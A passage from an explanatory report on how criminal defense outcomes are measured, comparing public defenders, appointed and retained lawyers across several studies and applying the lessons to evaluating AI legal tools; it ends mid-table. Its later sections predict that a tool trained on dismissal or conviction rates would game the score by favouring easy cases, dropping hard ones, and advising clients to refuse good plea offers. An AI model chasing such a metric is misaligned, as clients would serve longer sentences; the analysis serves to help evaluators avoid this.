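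Anderson and Heaton also compared codefendants, which holds the crime and the police work constant. The reduction in life sentences was at least as large, but the difference in expected time served fell to 0.75 years and could have been due to chance. There were far fewer such cases, so this comparison neither confirms nor contradicts the main estimate of time served.

A developer could use the same arithmetic to test an AI tool. If an office offers the tool in every fifth case, some lawyers will ignore it and others will use it in cases not assigned to have it. Comparing lawyers who used it with those who did not would mostly compare keen lawyers with reluctant ones. The developer can avoid this by comparing outcomes in the cases assigned the tool with outcomes in the rest, then dividing by the difference in use between the two groups. This works only if assignment changes how often lawyers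 use the tool. It may not, as in the experiment by Abrams and colleagues, where public defenders barely used the sentence predictor. If assignment raises use by only 5 percentage points, the division multiplies any chance difference in outcomes by twenty.

### Why the Philadelphia defenders did better

To find out why the results differed, Anderson and Heaton interviewed three judges, four current or recent public defenders and thirteen lawyers who took appointments. They concluded that appointed lawyers generally prepared less, which they attributed to pay, dependence on judges and working alone.

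The appointed lawyers received a flat fee for preparation, and their future work depended on the judges who chose them. Money for the defense came out of the court's budget, and a judge with a crowded calendar had reason to prefer lawyers who filed fewer motions. During the study period, appointed lawyers had to ask a judge for money to hire an expert or an investigator, and judges sometimes refused. The public defenders had salaries and their own fund for experts. At least one appointed lawyer denied that any of this affected how he worked.

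Most appointed lawyers practiced alone. One described "defense lawyer syndrome," in which a lawyer comes to believe that his theory of the case is much stronger than it is. Public defenders worked in pairs on every murder case from the start, with investigators and with specialists who researched the client's life for evidence that might reduce the sentence. Their colleagues could therefore point out a weak theory before the case reached a jury.

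The defenders also spent more time with their clients, partly to persuade them to take plea offers. Some appointed lawyers disapproved. One said that "time with the client was highly overrated" and that he generally accepted a client's wish to go to trial. The decision is the client's, but a lawyer can make sure that a frightened 22-year-old understands what life without parole means before turning down an offer.

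These explanations are less certain than the numbers. The researchers found interviewees by asking each one to suggest others, and nobody randomly assigned some appointed lawyers a partner or a salary to test the effect. Anderson also disclosed that he had worked for eight years in a unit of the public defender's organization that challenged death sentences, which could have influenced the interviews but not the clerk's log.

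Software could reproduce some of the Philadelphia defenders' advantages more easily than others. A tool could give appointed lawyers who work alone a second opinion on their theory of the case, if its developer can keep it from simply agreeing with them, but it could not make them independent of the judges who appoint them. Training a tool to match the defenders' rate of guilty pleas would copy the most visible part of their work without the preparation that made the pleas worth taking.

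### Codefendants in San Francisco

Murder cases are rare, and Philadelphia paid its appointed lawyers unusually little. San Francisco allows a comparison involving ordinary crimes and better-paid lawyers. State guidelines there call for appointed lawyers to earn about as much as comparable public defenders.

Shem-Tov's main comparison covers 7,164 people in cases where one defendant had a public defender and at least one other had an appointed lawyer. The public defender's office avoids representing two people in the same case because each may want to blame the other. A public defender in court therefore gets the police reports about an hour before the first hearing, talks to the defendants and picks which one the office will take.

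This assignment is not random, because a lawyer who wanted good statistics could pick the easier client. The head of the office told Shem-Tov that it tries to take the person in the most trouble. The local bar association, which manages the list of appointed lawyers, suggested that the office picks the cases that are easier to win. Neither pattern appears in the records, which show that the two groups of defendants within a case had similar charges, criminal histories, ages and races. An hour leaves little time to identify the easier client, but a lawyer may learn something in a conversation that is not in the records.

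Within the same case, people who started with a public defender were 3.9 percentage points less likely to be convicted, against an average of 60.9 percent. They were also 1.8 points less likely to be sentenced to prison, a 22 percent reduction, since only 7.9 percent of defendants received a prison sentence. Their chance of being sentenced to local jail, which is for shorter terms, did not measurably change. A score that counted only jail sentences would therefore not have shown these differences between the lawyers, even though prison is much worse than jail.

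The San Francisco and Philadelphia studies produced almost identical estimates of how public defenders affect convictions, although Shem-Tov contrasts his clear effect with Anderson and Heaton's finding of none. After adjustment, a public defender in Philadelphia reduced the chance of conviction on any charge by 3.7 percentage points, but the study had fewer defendants and so much switching between lawyers that the uncertainty was larger than the effect. Public defenders there could easily have had a modest effect that the study was too small to detect. A developer who tests a tool on a few hundred cases will face the same difficulty, and should not read an unclear result as proof that the tool changes nothing.

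The San Francisco figures may also be too low. If a public defender gets illegally seized evidence excluded, codefendants with appointed lawyers can benefit too, which narrows the gap in outcomes between the two groups of defendants.

Years of experience do not explain the defenders' advantage. The typical defendant with a public defender had a lawyer with about six years of experience, compared with 22 for the typical defendant with an appointed lawyer. The defenders had attended more selective law schools and handled many more of the city's cases during the period. When Shem-Tov adjusted for such characteristics, the difference in convictions almost disappeared while the difference in prison terms hardly changed, but both estimates became too imprecise to support firm conclusions. The qualities in a lawyer that affect whether a client is convicted may differ from those that affect how long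 he is imprisoned.

### Federal courts, where almost everyone is convicted

Iyengar (2007), in *An Analysis of the Performance of Federal Indigent Defense Counsel*, compared salaried federal defenders with private lawyers whom the federal courts pay by the hour. Federal districts are supposed to divide cases between them at random. For each district and year, she tested whether a defendant's age, race, offense and other characteristics predicted which kind of lawyer he got, and dropped any district-year where they did. She also asked the districts how they assigned cases and dropped several more. This left about 45,000 cases in 45 districts from 1997 to 2001. Her test cannot detect assignment that depends on something missing from the data.

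Conviction was a nearly useless measure in these courts. About 97 percent of defendants were convicted, and the appointed private lawyers' clients were only 0.3 percentage points more likely to be convicted than the public defenders' clients. Their sentences, however, were about five months longer when Iyengar adjusted for district, year, offense and defendant, and almost eight months longer by another method that separated pleas from trials. Both figures count people who were not convicted as having a sentence of zero.

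Most of the difference came from plea bargaining. The private lawyers' clients were nearly one percentage point less likely than public defenders' clients to plead guilty, and more than 8 points less likely to get a plea to a lesser charge. The charge matters a great deal in federal drug and weapons cases because it often carries a minimum sentence that the judge cannot reduce. A plea to the original charge and a plea to a lesser one are both convictions, so scoring a tool on convictions would give it no credit for getting the lesser charge.

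The average also hid a reversal between types of case. In weapons cases, the private lawyers' clients got sentences nearly a year and a half longer than the federal defenders' clients did. In immigration cases, their sentences were about two and a half months shorter. An office that bought a tool because of its average result could get one that does worse than its own lawyers in the kind of case it handles most.

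### The same lawyer, appointed and retained

When public defenders do better than appointed lawyers, the reason could be that better lawyers become public defenders, or that the same lawyer works differently under different conditions. *Is Your Lawyer a Lemon?* (Agan, Freedman and Owens, 2017) could partly separate these explanations because San Antonio's felony courts relied almost entirely on private lawyers, two-thirds of whom took both appointed and paying clients in the same year. The figures below come from this 2017 draft; a journal version appeared in 2021.

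Researchers examined 64,209 felony charges filed between 2005 and 2013. Clients with appointed lawyers were 18.3 percentage points more likely to be convicted than clients who had hired their own. Differences between the cases explained 44 percent of this gap. About 8 points remained when the researchers compared the same lawyer's appointed and hired work in the same year on similar cases, so the lawyer's general ability can't explain that part. For dismissals, the raw gap was 13.5 points, of which 6.1 remained.

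Agan and colleagues think that effort explains much of the rest. The county's fees gave lawyers little reason to spend long on appointed cases, and the researchers found little sign that better matches between lawyers and clients would have helped. But clients' ability to pay was not random. A paying client may also have had relatives who found witnesses, or a job that impressed the judge. The researchers ran several checks and concluded that such unrecorded differences probably played a small part, but these checks are weaker evidence than the clerk's assignments in Philadelphia.

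In the San Antonio data, the sentencing gap between clients of appointed lawyers and paying clients also depends on whom the measure includes. When everyone was counted, with zero for those who got no sentence, appointed lawyers' clients received sentences about twice as long as paying clients did. Among convicted people only, the difference was 11 percent and could have been due to chance. After adjusting for differences in the cases and the lawyers, the gap was 53 percent for everyone and 13 percent for convicted people. A measure restricted to convicted people ignores a lawyer's success in avoiding convictions.

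The finding about effort applies indirectly to an AI tool. Software does the same work for an appointed client as for a paying one, if someone runs it on both. But the appointed lawyer still has to open the recordings it flags, and the tool doesn't change that lawyer's fee.

### A recent comparison without adjustment

Most offices will never have a controlled study of their own lawyers. They are more likely to have an evaluation like *The State of Defense*, the Public Policy Research Institute's December 2025 report on Travis County, Texas. The county, which includes Austin, divides cases between a public defender's office and a panel of private lawyers. The evaluators describe the assignment as mostly random, with exceptions for returning clients and some other cases. They compared the two groups' results without adjusting for differences in the kinds of cases each handled.

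Among cases assigned in 2024 and closed by April 2025, 18.7 percent of the public defender's ended in a conviction, compared with 31.2 percent of the panel's and 13.1 percent of retained lawyers'. The panel had more serious cases, with the two highest felony levels below capital murder making up 10 percent of its caseload and 6 percent of the public defender's.

That cannot be the whole explanation. In 2021, when the office was new and small, its share of these serious felonies was 15 percent, compared with 12 percent for the panel. Its conviction rate was still lower, at 17.5 percent compared with 26.2 percent. The office may have been better, or its clients may have had shorter criminal records or weaker evidence against them. The office also used investigators in about 20 percent of its cases, while the panel's lawyers used them in 2 or 3 percent.

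Whether the public defender's clients or the panel's fared better on detention before trial depends on which of two county measures is used. Over the whole period, 79.2 percent of the public defender's clients spent some time in jail while their case was open, compared with 73.7 percent of the panel's. But for cases assigned in 2024, the public defender's clients spent an average of 21 days in jail, compared with 34 for the panel's.

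The average length of prison sentences was even less reliable. For 2021 cases, it was 3,441 days for the public defender's clients and 2,182 for the panel's. By 2024, the office had the shorter average, 1,419 days against 1,879. The office's 2021 average covers about 21 people, so one or two very long sentences could have changed it greatly. A vendor could easily pick a year in which a measure like this made its product look good.

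### Studies that found no difference, or the reverse

Not all research favors public defenders. Anderson and Heaton list several earlier studies that found little or no difference between kinds of lawyer, including one from 2010 in which neither public defenders nor private lawyers had a direct effect on imprisonment or sentence length. Most of these studies relied on statistical adjustment, not random assignment. When Anderson and Heaton applied the same approach to their own data, most of the effect of having a public defender disappeared, so the method may explain some of the earlier findings of no difference. Those findings could also be accurate, because other cities may have had better appointed lawyers than Philadelphia.

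Hoffman, Rubin and Shepherd compared public defenders with retained lawyers in *An Empirical Study of Public Defender Effectiveness* (2005). They had sentencing data for 3,777 of the felony cases filed in Denver in 2002, and found that the public defenders' clients received harsher sentences. This does not contradict the Philadelphia result, since a public defender could do better than an appointed lawyer and worse than a retained one.

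Hoffman and colleagues also doubted that the public defenders' work fully explained their worse results. Many defendants who qualified for a public defender seemed able to find money for a private lawyer when the charges were serious enough. The researchers suspected that defendants who were innocent or had a strong case also found the money, which would leave public defenders with harder cases. The data did not include prior convictions or whether the client was in jail before trial, and both omissions could make public defenders look worse than they are.

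They complained that earlier researchers had mostly measured the wrong things, such as how soon the lawyer met the client, how many motions the lawyer filed or how often clients pleaded guilty. They argued that defendants care most about how long they will be locked up. That is probably true of many defendants, but not of the father with the green card in the earlier example.

One study they cite, by Roger Hanson and others for the National Center for State Courts in 1992, reverses the usual ranking. The conviction rate was 88 percent for public defenders' clients, 83 percent for appointed lawyers' clients and 88 percent for retained lawyers' clients. The dismissal rate was 9 percent for both public defenders and appointed lawyers, and 13 percent for retained lawyers. The rates of charge reduction were within 3 points of each other, with retained lawyers lowest. Depending on the measure chosen,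 someone could use this study to recommend any of the three or to say that they were all the same.

### How the verdict changes with the measure

The studies with the best designs agree that public defenders' clients spent less time in prison than appointed lawyers' clients. Both groups were human lawyers, so the size of the difference does not predict what an AI tool would achieve. But a poorly chosen measure would mislead a tool too, because one rewarded for avoiding guilty pleas would have learned to imitate Philadelphia's appointed lawyers, whose clients spent longer in prison.

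In the table, "adjusted" means that the researchers used random assignment, compared codefendants or adjusted for differences between cases.

| Measure | Study | Result | Who looks better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convicted of anything | Anderson and Heaton | 3.7 points lower with public defenders, adjusted; could be chance | No clear difference |
| Convicted of anything | Shem-Tov | 3.9 points lower with public defenders, adjusted | Public defenders |
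| Convicted of anything | Iyengar | 0.3 points lower with public defenders, adjusted | Public defenders, barely |
| Convicted of anything | Agan and colleagues | About 8 points higher when the same lawyer is appointed, adjusted | Retained lawyers |
| Convicted of anything | Public Policy Research Institute | 18.7% for public defenders, 31.2% for the panel, unadjusted | Public defenders |
| Convicted of anything | Hanson and others, cited by Hoffman and colleagues | 88% for public defenders, 83% for appointed lawyers | Appointed lawyers |
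| Convicted of murder | Anderson and Heaton | 19% lower with public defenders, adjusted; weak evidence | Public defenders |
| Avoided a guilty plea | Anderson and Heaton | Guilty pleas 21 points more common with public defenders, adjusted | Appointed lawyers |
| Life sentence | Anderson and Heaton | 62% less likely with public defenders, adjusted | Public defenders |
| Prison sentence | Shem-Tov | 22% less likely with public defenders, adjusted | Public defenders |
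| Local jail sentence | Shem-Tov | 0.3 points more likely with public defenders, adjusted; could be chance | No clear difference |
| Expected time served | Anderson and Heaton | 24% less with public defenders, adjusted | Public defenders |
| Sentence length, everyone | Iyengar | 5 to 8 months shorter with public defenders, adjusted | Public defenders |
| Sentence length, everyone | Hoffman and colleagues | Harsher with public defenders than with retained lawyers | Retained lawyers |
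| Sentence length, convicted people only | Agan and colleagues | 13% longer when the same lawyer is appointed, adjusted; could be chance | No clear difference |
| Any time in jail before the outcome | Public Policy Research Institute | 79.2% for public defenders, 73.7% for the panel, unadjusted | Panel lawyers |
| Days in jail before the outcome | Public Policy Research Institute | 21 for public defenders, 34 for the panel, unadjusted | Public defenders |

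## Conviction and dismissal rates

A conviction rate can count convictions on any charge or only those on the original charge. The driver with the bag of pills is charged with possession with intent to sell. If he pleads guilty to simple possession, an evaluator using the first measure would count a loss, and one using the second would count a win. In the Philadelphia murder study, the conviction rate was about 80 percent counting any charge and about 55 percent counting only murder.

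### What counts as a conviction

The simplest measure counts any conviction, so it gives a lawyer no credit for getting the charge reduced. Counting only convictions on the most serious original charge gives that credit, but makes the score depend partly on the prosecutor. A prosecutor who expects to bargain can file a charge he doubts he could prove, which almost any lawyer or tool can then get reduced.

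In *The Luck of the Draw*, Abrams and Yoon (2007) studied 76 public defenders in Las Vegas whose office assigned felony cases to them at random. About 74 percent of the clients who pleaded guilty did so to the original charge. Male lawyers' clients were about 3 percentage points more likely to do so than female lawyers' clients, but there was no clear difference in how often or how long the two groups' clients were incarcerated. A score that penalized pleas to the original charge would therefore have ranked the women higher for something that did not detectably change their clients' sentences. The score would still carry some information, because lawyers with ten more years in the office had a rate of pleas to the original charge that was 3.7 points lower, and their clients also got shorter sentences.

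Many states also have outcomes that fall between conviction and dismissal. In Texas, deferred adjudication lets a judge accept a guilty plea and put the defendant on probation without convicting him. The judge dismisses the case if he completes probation, and can convict and sentence him without a trial if he doesn't. *Disposition Types*, from the National Center for State Courts, also includes "adjudication withheld," "case continued without finding" and "probation before conviction." An evaluator has to decide how to count each of these outcomes. The count can also depend on when it is made, since the same case may be open this year and dismissed next year.

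Federal immigration law generally treats a guilty plea followed by court-ordered probation as a conviction, even if the state court later dismisses the case. A tool that scored deferred adjudication as a success could therefore recommend it to the father with the green card, and he could be deported even though he has no conviction under Texas law.

### Dismissals that leave the case alive

*Attorney Value-Added and Racial Disparities in the Criminal Justice System* (Mikdash, Hoekstra and Oh, 2026) scores defense lawyers by how often their clients' charges end in dismissal, counting acquittals as dismissals. The paper justifies this measure partly by saying that prosecutors cannot pursue a charge once it has been dismissed, but in Texas, where the study was done, they often can.

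The study uses court records from Travis County. The county's glossary counts a case as dismissed when prosecutors drop it for lack of evidence, but also when they drop it to refile or because the defendant was convicted in another case. In *Hughes v. State*, a Texas case from 2000, a defendant argued that the dismissal of a misdemeanor charge barred a later felony trial. The court replied that a dismissal does not stop a grand jury from charging someone again over the same events. A database that covers only misdemeanors would record such a dismissal as a success for the defense, even though the client then faced a felony charge.

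A judge may not be able to dismiss a case permanently. TDCAA's *Trial Court May Not Dismiss With Prejudice*, a summary from the Texas prosecutors' association, describes a case in which the police officer did not appear in court. The judge refused to postpone, so the prosecutor asked for a dismissal that would allow refiling. The judge instead dismissed the case permanently, which an appeals court ruled was an abuse of discretion.

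Labels differ between courts as well. The City of Albuquerque lists "Dismissed – Case Proceeding in District Court" as one category. A program that counted every label starting with "Dismissed" as a defense win would include cases that had only moved to another court.

The dismissal rate also depends on how cases are counted. Measures for Justice, a nonprofit that publishes court data, treats all charges filed against one person on the same day as a single case. Someone arrested twice in a month therefore has two cases, and in a plea bargain the prosecutor can drop one in return for a guilty plea in the other. The dismissal rate is then 50 percent, although the client may have gained very little.

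False dismissals do limited harm in a study like Mikdash and colleagues', where cases were assigned to lawyers by rotation. Each lawyer should get about the same share of them, so they mostly add noise. They are more dangerous when a tool is trained to win dismissals, because a tool rewarded equally for false and real dismissals can learn to produce whichever kind is easier to get.

A careful developer could remove many of them. Texas requires prosecutors to give written reasons when they dismiss a case, and the developer could sort dismissals by those reasons. The developer could also wait until the deadline for refiling has passed, which for most Texas misdemeanors is two years after the offense. But the tool would probably have changed several times before that score was available.

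### The case for counting dismissals

Despite these problems, conviction and dismissal rates have strong advantages. Courts everywhere record how cases end. Tennessee courts, for example, require clerks to choose a manner of disposition from a list that includes acquittal, conviction after trial, dismissal and a guilty plea as charged, and cannot process an entry without one. The clerk has no stake in the result, while a vendor reporting how many hours its product saved does have a stake in the figure.

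Nearly every client also wants a real dismissal, which means no sentence, no conviction on his record and no more court dates. The citizen who needed to get back to work and the father with the green card disagreed about the plea offer, but both would have taken a dismissal if they could have had one without giving anything up. They differed only over how much jail time they would risk to get one.

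The measure is more informative in some courts than in others. In the federal courts that Iyengar studied, almost everyone was convicted, so convictions hardly distinguished one type of lawyer from another. In Mikdash and colleagues' data, 53 percent of charges were dismissed, which leaves much more room for lawyers' results to differ. Abrams and Yoon, who studied felony cases, suggest that incarceration and its length may matter more to defendants than conviction does, because so many of them are convicted.

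### Measuring one lawyer's effect

A lawyer's raw dismissal rate reflects the cases she gets and, if she has few cases, luck. *Learning Smooth Populations of Parameters with Trial Heterogeneity* (2025) compares conviction rates for different types of lawyer across Pennsylvania's counties. The number of cases handled by appointed counsel ranged from 1 to 24,740 per county. A county with one case has a conviction rate of either 0 or 100 percent, so its rate can't be used to judge its lawyers.

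Mikdash and colleagues deal with both problems by estimating each lawyer's value-added, which is how much she changes results compared with other lawyers who handle similar cases. Economists developed the method to rate schoolteachers. It works well in Travis County because the county assigned misdemeanor cases from a "wheel," an alphabetical list of eligible private lawyers who took turns.

The researchers began with 52,685 misdemeanor charges from 2013 to 2022 in which the defendant had an appointed lawyer. They removed charges where the lawyer might not have been assigned at random, such as those where a judge had picked the lawyer. They also left out defendants they identified as Hispanic, who might have asked for a Spanish speaker, and assault charges, which often come with felonies that some of the lawyers could not take. After they dropped open cases and lawyers with few charges, 20,895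 charges and 180 lawyers remained. In this sample, the type of charge and the defendant's age, sex, race and record did not predict how good the assigned lawyer was, as one would expect if the rotation worked.

The calculation starts with a regression, a formula fitted to the data, that estimates each charge's chance of dismissal from the type of charge, the defendant's sex, age and previous arrests, the weekday of filing, and the court and month. Suppose the estimate for a theft charge is 50 percent. Dismissal counts as 1 and any other outcome as 0, so the lawyer gets 1 − 0.5 = +0.5 if the charge is dismissed and 0 − 0.5 = −0.5 if it is not. Including the court and month keeps her score from falling because of a strict judge or a month when prosecutors dropped few cases.

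A lawyer's score for a given month is the average of these leftovers from all her other months. If her score for March 2018 included that month, a lucky dismissal then would raise both the score and the result it is supposed to predict, so the score would look more accurate than it is.

The last step allows for luck. The researchers multiply each lawyer's average by a shrinkage factor:

between-lawyer variance ÷ (between-lawyer variance + within-lawyer variance ÷ number of cases)

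Variance measures spread. The between-lawyer variance shows how much lawyers really differ, and the within-lawyer variance shows how much results vary from case to case for the same lawyer. In an invented example, the between-lawyer variance is 0.001, which means that lawyers typically differ from the average by about 3 percentage points. The within-lawyer variance is 0.25, the figure for a yes-or-no result with even odds. Two lawyers both average 10 percentage points above prediction, one over 25 cases and the other over 250.

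For 25 cases: 0.001 ÷ (0.001 + 0.25 ÷ 25) ≈ 0.09, so her 10 points shrink to 0.9.

For 250 cases: 0.001 ÷ (0.001 + 0.25 ÷ 250) = 0.5, so her 10 points shrink to 5.

Over 25 cases, luck alone typically moves an average by 10 points, so the first lawyer's record is very weak evidence that she is better than anyone else. In the real data, shrinkage cut the standard deviation of the scores (their typical distance from the average) from 4.5 points to 2.4. Likewise, if an office tries two versions of a tool on 25 cases each and one has a dismissal rate 10 points higher, the office has learned almost nothing about which version is better.

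### What the dismissal score misses

A lawyer one standard deviation better than average raised the chance of dismissal by 2.4 percentage points, from a base of 52.8 percent. The gap between lawyers at the 10th and 90th percentiles was about 6 points. But the same one-standard-deviation improvement lowered the chance of a jail sentence by only about 0.8 points, from a base of 33 percent, so most of the extra dismissals probably went to people who would otherwise have received probation or a fine.

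The researchers found no detectable effect on the length of jail sentences. They estimated a reduction of 0.07 days, compared with an average sentence of about 12 days, counting people who got no jail as zero. People who went to jail got about 38 days on average, so keeping 0.8 clients in a hundred out of jail should save about 0.3 days per client. The study is not precise enough to rule out a saving of that size, but a saving of more than about half a day is unlikely.

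The researchers also scored the same lawyers on how often their clients went to jail. A difference of one standard deviation in this score corresponded to a 2.5-point difference in the jail rate, about three times the difference they found using the dismissal score. They report that the two scores are strongly correlated, but some of that correlation may be shared luck, because both scores come from the same cases and one lucky dismissal improves a lawyer's record on both. If the goal is to keep clients out of jail, it seems better to measure that directly.

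A single score can also hide who benefits. The spread in lawyers' dismissal scores was about 4 points for Black defendants and 2 for White defendants, so a Black defendant's outcome depended more on which lawyer he got. Lawyers who were 10 points better than average for Black clients were only 0.6 points better for White clients. The true link is probably stronger, because the average lawyer had fewer than 40 charges against Black defendants, and scores based on so few charges are noisy, which makes the link look weaker. Still, one overall score would be a poor guide to how well a lawyer serves either group. Results for White defendants would also dominate the average, because they faced two-thirds of the charges.

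Nobody has run this comparison on a defense tool, so software may not have the same gap. An evaluator can check by calculating the score separately for each group, although each score will be noisier because it is based on fewer cases. A tool that raised the dismissal rate by 3 percentage points overall could be raising it by 4.5 points for White clients and not at all for Black clients.

The researchers also found that having a lawyer in the top tenth, rather than another lawyer, helped Black defendants more than White ones, mostly through dismissals before trial and on charges that are hard to prove, such as disorderly conduct or resisting arrest. They found no sign that these lawyers filed more motions or went to trial more often for Black clients, though the estimates for motions were imprecise. They think the advantage comes from work before trial, including dealings with prosecutors.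 A model trained only on filed documents would have very little information about this work.

A developer also can't identify the best lawyers to imitate from their résumés. The better lawyers in Travis County had slightly less experience and were less likely to have attended a top-20 law school. Experience, school and race together explained only 8 percent of the differences in scores. In Las Vegas, where Abrams and Yoon measured incarceration and sentence length, experience did help. The cases and the kinds of lawyer also differed, so the choice of measure may not explain the different result.

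### Similar estimates from North Carolina

Landon (2025), in *Essays on Public Defense, Juvenile Crime, and Education*, estimated the quality of private lawyers who took appointed cases in North Carolina. In felony cases, a lawyer one standard deviation better raised the chance of dismissal by 5.5 percent and cut the chance of incarceration by 6.5 percent. These are relative changes, while the Travis County figures above are in percentage points. In relative terms, the Travis County figures are about 5 percent for dismissal and 2.4 percent for jail.

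The two studies agree closely on dismissals but not on incarceration. Felonies lead to prison more often, so a good lawyer may have more chances to keep felony clients out. The studies may also define lawyer quality differently, because Landon measured it by incarceration, probation and guilty pleas as well as dismissal. If the 6.5 percent comes from a score based on incarceration, the fairer comparison is with the 8 percent that Mikdash and colleagues found when they scored lawyers on jail directly. Mikdash and colleagues also consider their assignment of cases closer to random than Landon's, so the North Carolina scores could still partly reflect differences in the lawyers' cases.

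### How a tool could chase the rate

The failures below are predictions about what a tool would learn if it were trained to maximize a dismissal score. The lawyers in these studies were not trained that way.

Optimizing for dismissals can steer effort toward cases that are easy to win. Cheong and colleagues report that defenders want software that sorts large amounts of evidence by what is worth examining. What is worth examining depends on the goal. Suppose a lawyer has one free afternoon. She could watch a store's security video, which would raise a shoplifting client's chance of dismissal from 40 to 70 percent. Or she could collect the childhood records of a robbery client who will almost certainly be convicted, which might take three years off his sentence. A tool trained on dismissals would send her to the video.

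A vendor can also choose the cases that go into its record. Abrams and Yoon describe two imaginary lawyers, one of whom has better results only because she picks defendants who are likely to be acquitted. Software could select cases this way without anyone intending it. If a tool declines to advise on cases where it has low confidence, and the evaluator leaves those cases out, its score won't include the hardest clients.

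A tool scored on convictions for any charge would also not learn to bargain well. Once a dismissal is no longer possible, every remaining result gets the same score, from a fine to twenty years in prison. Training would therefore not teach the model which plea is better in the cases where most of the punishment is at stake.

Counting charges one at a time creates a different problem, because the deal with more dismissals can be worse for the client. Suppose a client facing five counts can take either of two deals. In one, he pleads guilty to two misdemeanors, serves six months and has three counts dropped. In the other, he pleads guilty to one felony, serves three years and has four counts dropped. The second deal has the higher dismissal rate, 80 percent compared with 60, but keeps him locked up two and a half years longer. The prosecutor may give up nothing by offering it, because judges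 often let sentences for several counts run at the same time.

The most dangerous failure of a tool that optimizes conviction rates is probably advising clients to refuse good plea offers. A guilty plea always counts as a conviction, while a trial has some chance of avoiding one. A tool that minimized only convictions would advise a client to turn down a plea deal with a small fine for a 2 percent chance of acquittal, even if losing meant ten years in prison.

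### One hundred clients

Suppose two tools advise the same 100 clients, all charged with the same felony. The evidence is weak in 40 cases, and both tools help get those dismissed. In the other 60, the prosecutor offers one year in prison for a guilty plea. Each of these clients has a 20 percent chance of acquittal at trial and will get five years if convicted. Tool A minimizes convictions and advises all 60 to refuse the offer. Tool B minimizes expected time in prison and advises all 60 to accept. Every client follows the advice, and exactly 20 percent of the trials end in acquittal.

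| Result | Tool A | Tool B |
|---|---|---|
| Dismissed before trial | 40 | 40 |
| Acquitted at trial | 12 | 0 |
| Convicted at trial | 48 | 0 |
| Convicted by guilty plea | 0 | 60 |
| Total convicted | 48 | 60 |
| Total years in prison | 240 | 60 |

An office that chose a tool by its conviction rate would buy Tool A, whose clients spend four times as long in prison. For each conviction Tool A avoids, its clients serve 15 more years in total, spread across those who lost at trial. With these sentences, going to trial leads to more prison time on average unless the chance of acquittal is above 80 percent.

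The 12 acquittals still matter, especially if some of the acquitted clients were innocent. A client who would be deported for any conviction might reasonably take the gamble Tool A recommends. But Tool A recommends it to every client, including those who would much rather serve one year than risk five.

### What case-mix adjustment can repair

Adjusting for case mix would not help the office choose between these two tools, because their clients were identical. Adjustment helps when one tool's cases were easier in ways the records show. Random assignment also evens out unrecorded differences, if the evaluator counts every case assigned to each tool, including those where the tool declined to advise.

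Neither method changes what the score rewards. A tool can be compared fairly and still neglect the robbery client, refuse good plea offers, or accept three more years in prison to get one more count dropped. A stricter definition of dismissal would help with refiled cases, and scoring whole cases would remove the reward for dropped counts. But the score will reward a one-year sentence over a five-year sentence only if it includes sentence length.

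Adjusting for the charge can introduce an error if the evaluator uses the final charge instead of the initial one. Mikdash and colleagues left felonies out because their data showed only the final level of the offense, while the county had assigned lawyers according to the initial level. Suppose a tool helps get a robbery charge reduced to theft. If the evaluator compares that client with other people convicted of theft, his result looks ordinary and the tool's score leaves out the reduction, its main achievement. An evaluator should adjust only for facts that were settled before the tool was first used on the case.

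## Sentence length and time served

In the example of the hundred clients, an office that compared the two tools on time in prison instead of convictions would have bought Tool B, whose clients served a quarter as long.

The main argument for measuring sentences is that the number of months reflects how severe a punishment is. It also reflects a lawyer's success in getting a charge reduced, if the reduction shortens the sentence. Sentence length is useful even where nearly every defendant is convicted, and it showed the Philadelphia public defenders' advantage, which did not appear in the overall conviction rate. The difficulty is deciding which months to count.

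### What "four years" can mean

A poorly designed program could record "four years" for three different sentences. Suppose Ann gets two to four years in prison. A parole board can release her after two years at the earliest, and four years is her maximum. Ben gets a suspended four-year sentence, so he goes home and serves the term only if he breaks the court's conditions. Carl gets four years of probation, so he lives at home under supervision, and the judge can lock him up if he violates the rules.

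The minimum and maximum terms of a prison sentence can be far apart. Anderson and Heaton report that Philadelphia murder defendants who were first assigned appointed lawyers and received a prison term other than life had an average minimum of about 8.5 years and an average maximum of 18.6 years.

Time served also differs from sentence length. Kaeble (2021), in *Time Served in State Prison, 2018*, used records from 44 states to study people leaving prison for the first time on a sentence of more than a year. On average, they had served 44 percent of their maximum sentence. The share was 35 percent for drug possession and 68 percent for rape. At those rates, someone with a four-year maximum sentence would serve about 17 months for drug possession or 33 months for rape. These figures exclude time in local jail, including any before conviction.

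A tool that minimized the announced sentence could give bad advice. For example, one offense might carry a three-year sentence and require people to serve 85 percent of it, while another carries five years but usually allows release after 40 percent. The tool would recommend the first, and the client would serve about two and a half years instead of two.

### Projecting time served

Nobody knows at sentencing how long a person will serve, so an evaluator must either wait years to find out or estimate it. Anderson and Heaton estimated it from the records of past prisoners. They describe the result as what a well-informed lawyer would tell a client who asked how long he could expect to serve.

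The weakness is that only people who have left prison have a complete record, and most of those in Anderson and Heaton's data were sentenced in the 1980s and early 1990s. The number of states requiring violent felons to serve at least 85 percent of their sentences rose from four in 1990 to 28 by 1998, so projections from this data run low. They can still be used to compare two tools, but a tool that quoted them to a client deciding whether to plead guilty would understate how long he will serve.

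Projections of time served on life sentences may be off by more. Pennsylvania does not allow parole from life sentences, so Anderson and Heaton based their projection only on prisoners serving life who had died in prison. Someone sentenced at 22 in 1980 would be in their data only if he died before his mid-forties. If many of the deaths were that early, the projection understates how long a life sentence lasts and so undervalues the defense work that avoids one.

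### Life and death sentences

To include life sentences in an average, researchers have to assign them a length. For one of their measures, Anderson and Heaton set both life and death sentences at 40 years, which they call "admittedly arbitrary." The U.S. Sentencing Commission, the federal agency that writes sentencing guidelines, counts life as 470 months, or about 39 years, because that roughly matches how much longer federal defendants can expect to live. Kaeble sets life and death sentences at 100 years, which makes the average murder sentence 48.8 years for people who left prison in 2018, including those who died there. Excluding life sentences, death sentences and deaths in prison, the average was 20.2 years.

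The number of years assigned to a life sentence affects how much a tool gains by preventing one. Suppose a lawyer has ten murder clients, and nine get 20 years and one gets life. The average is 22 years if life counts as 40 and 28 if it counts as 100. If the evaluator drops the life sentence because it has no number, the average is 20, and the lawyer's worst result doesn't count against her.

Excluding life and death sentences would have hidden much of what the Philadelphia defenders achieved. Among defendants who got neither, the average maximum sentence was 17.0 years for those assigned to public defenders and 18.6 for those assigned to appointed lawyers, a difference that could be due to chance. A client who gets 30 years instead of life also raises this average, which makes the defender's results look worse even though the client did better.

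Capping sentence length in the measure also hides reductions above the cap. If every sentence over 470 months counts as 470, a tool gets no credit for reducing a 60-year sentence to 40 years, even though a 20-year-old who serves the full term would leave prison at 60 instead of 80.

### Five clients and a misleading average

People make the same mistake more often at the mild end of the scale, where they leave out clients who got no prison time. In this invented example, two lawyers each represent the same five people.

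| Client's charge | Lawyer A | Lawyer B |
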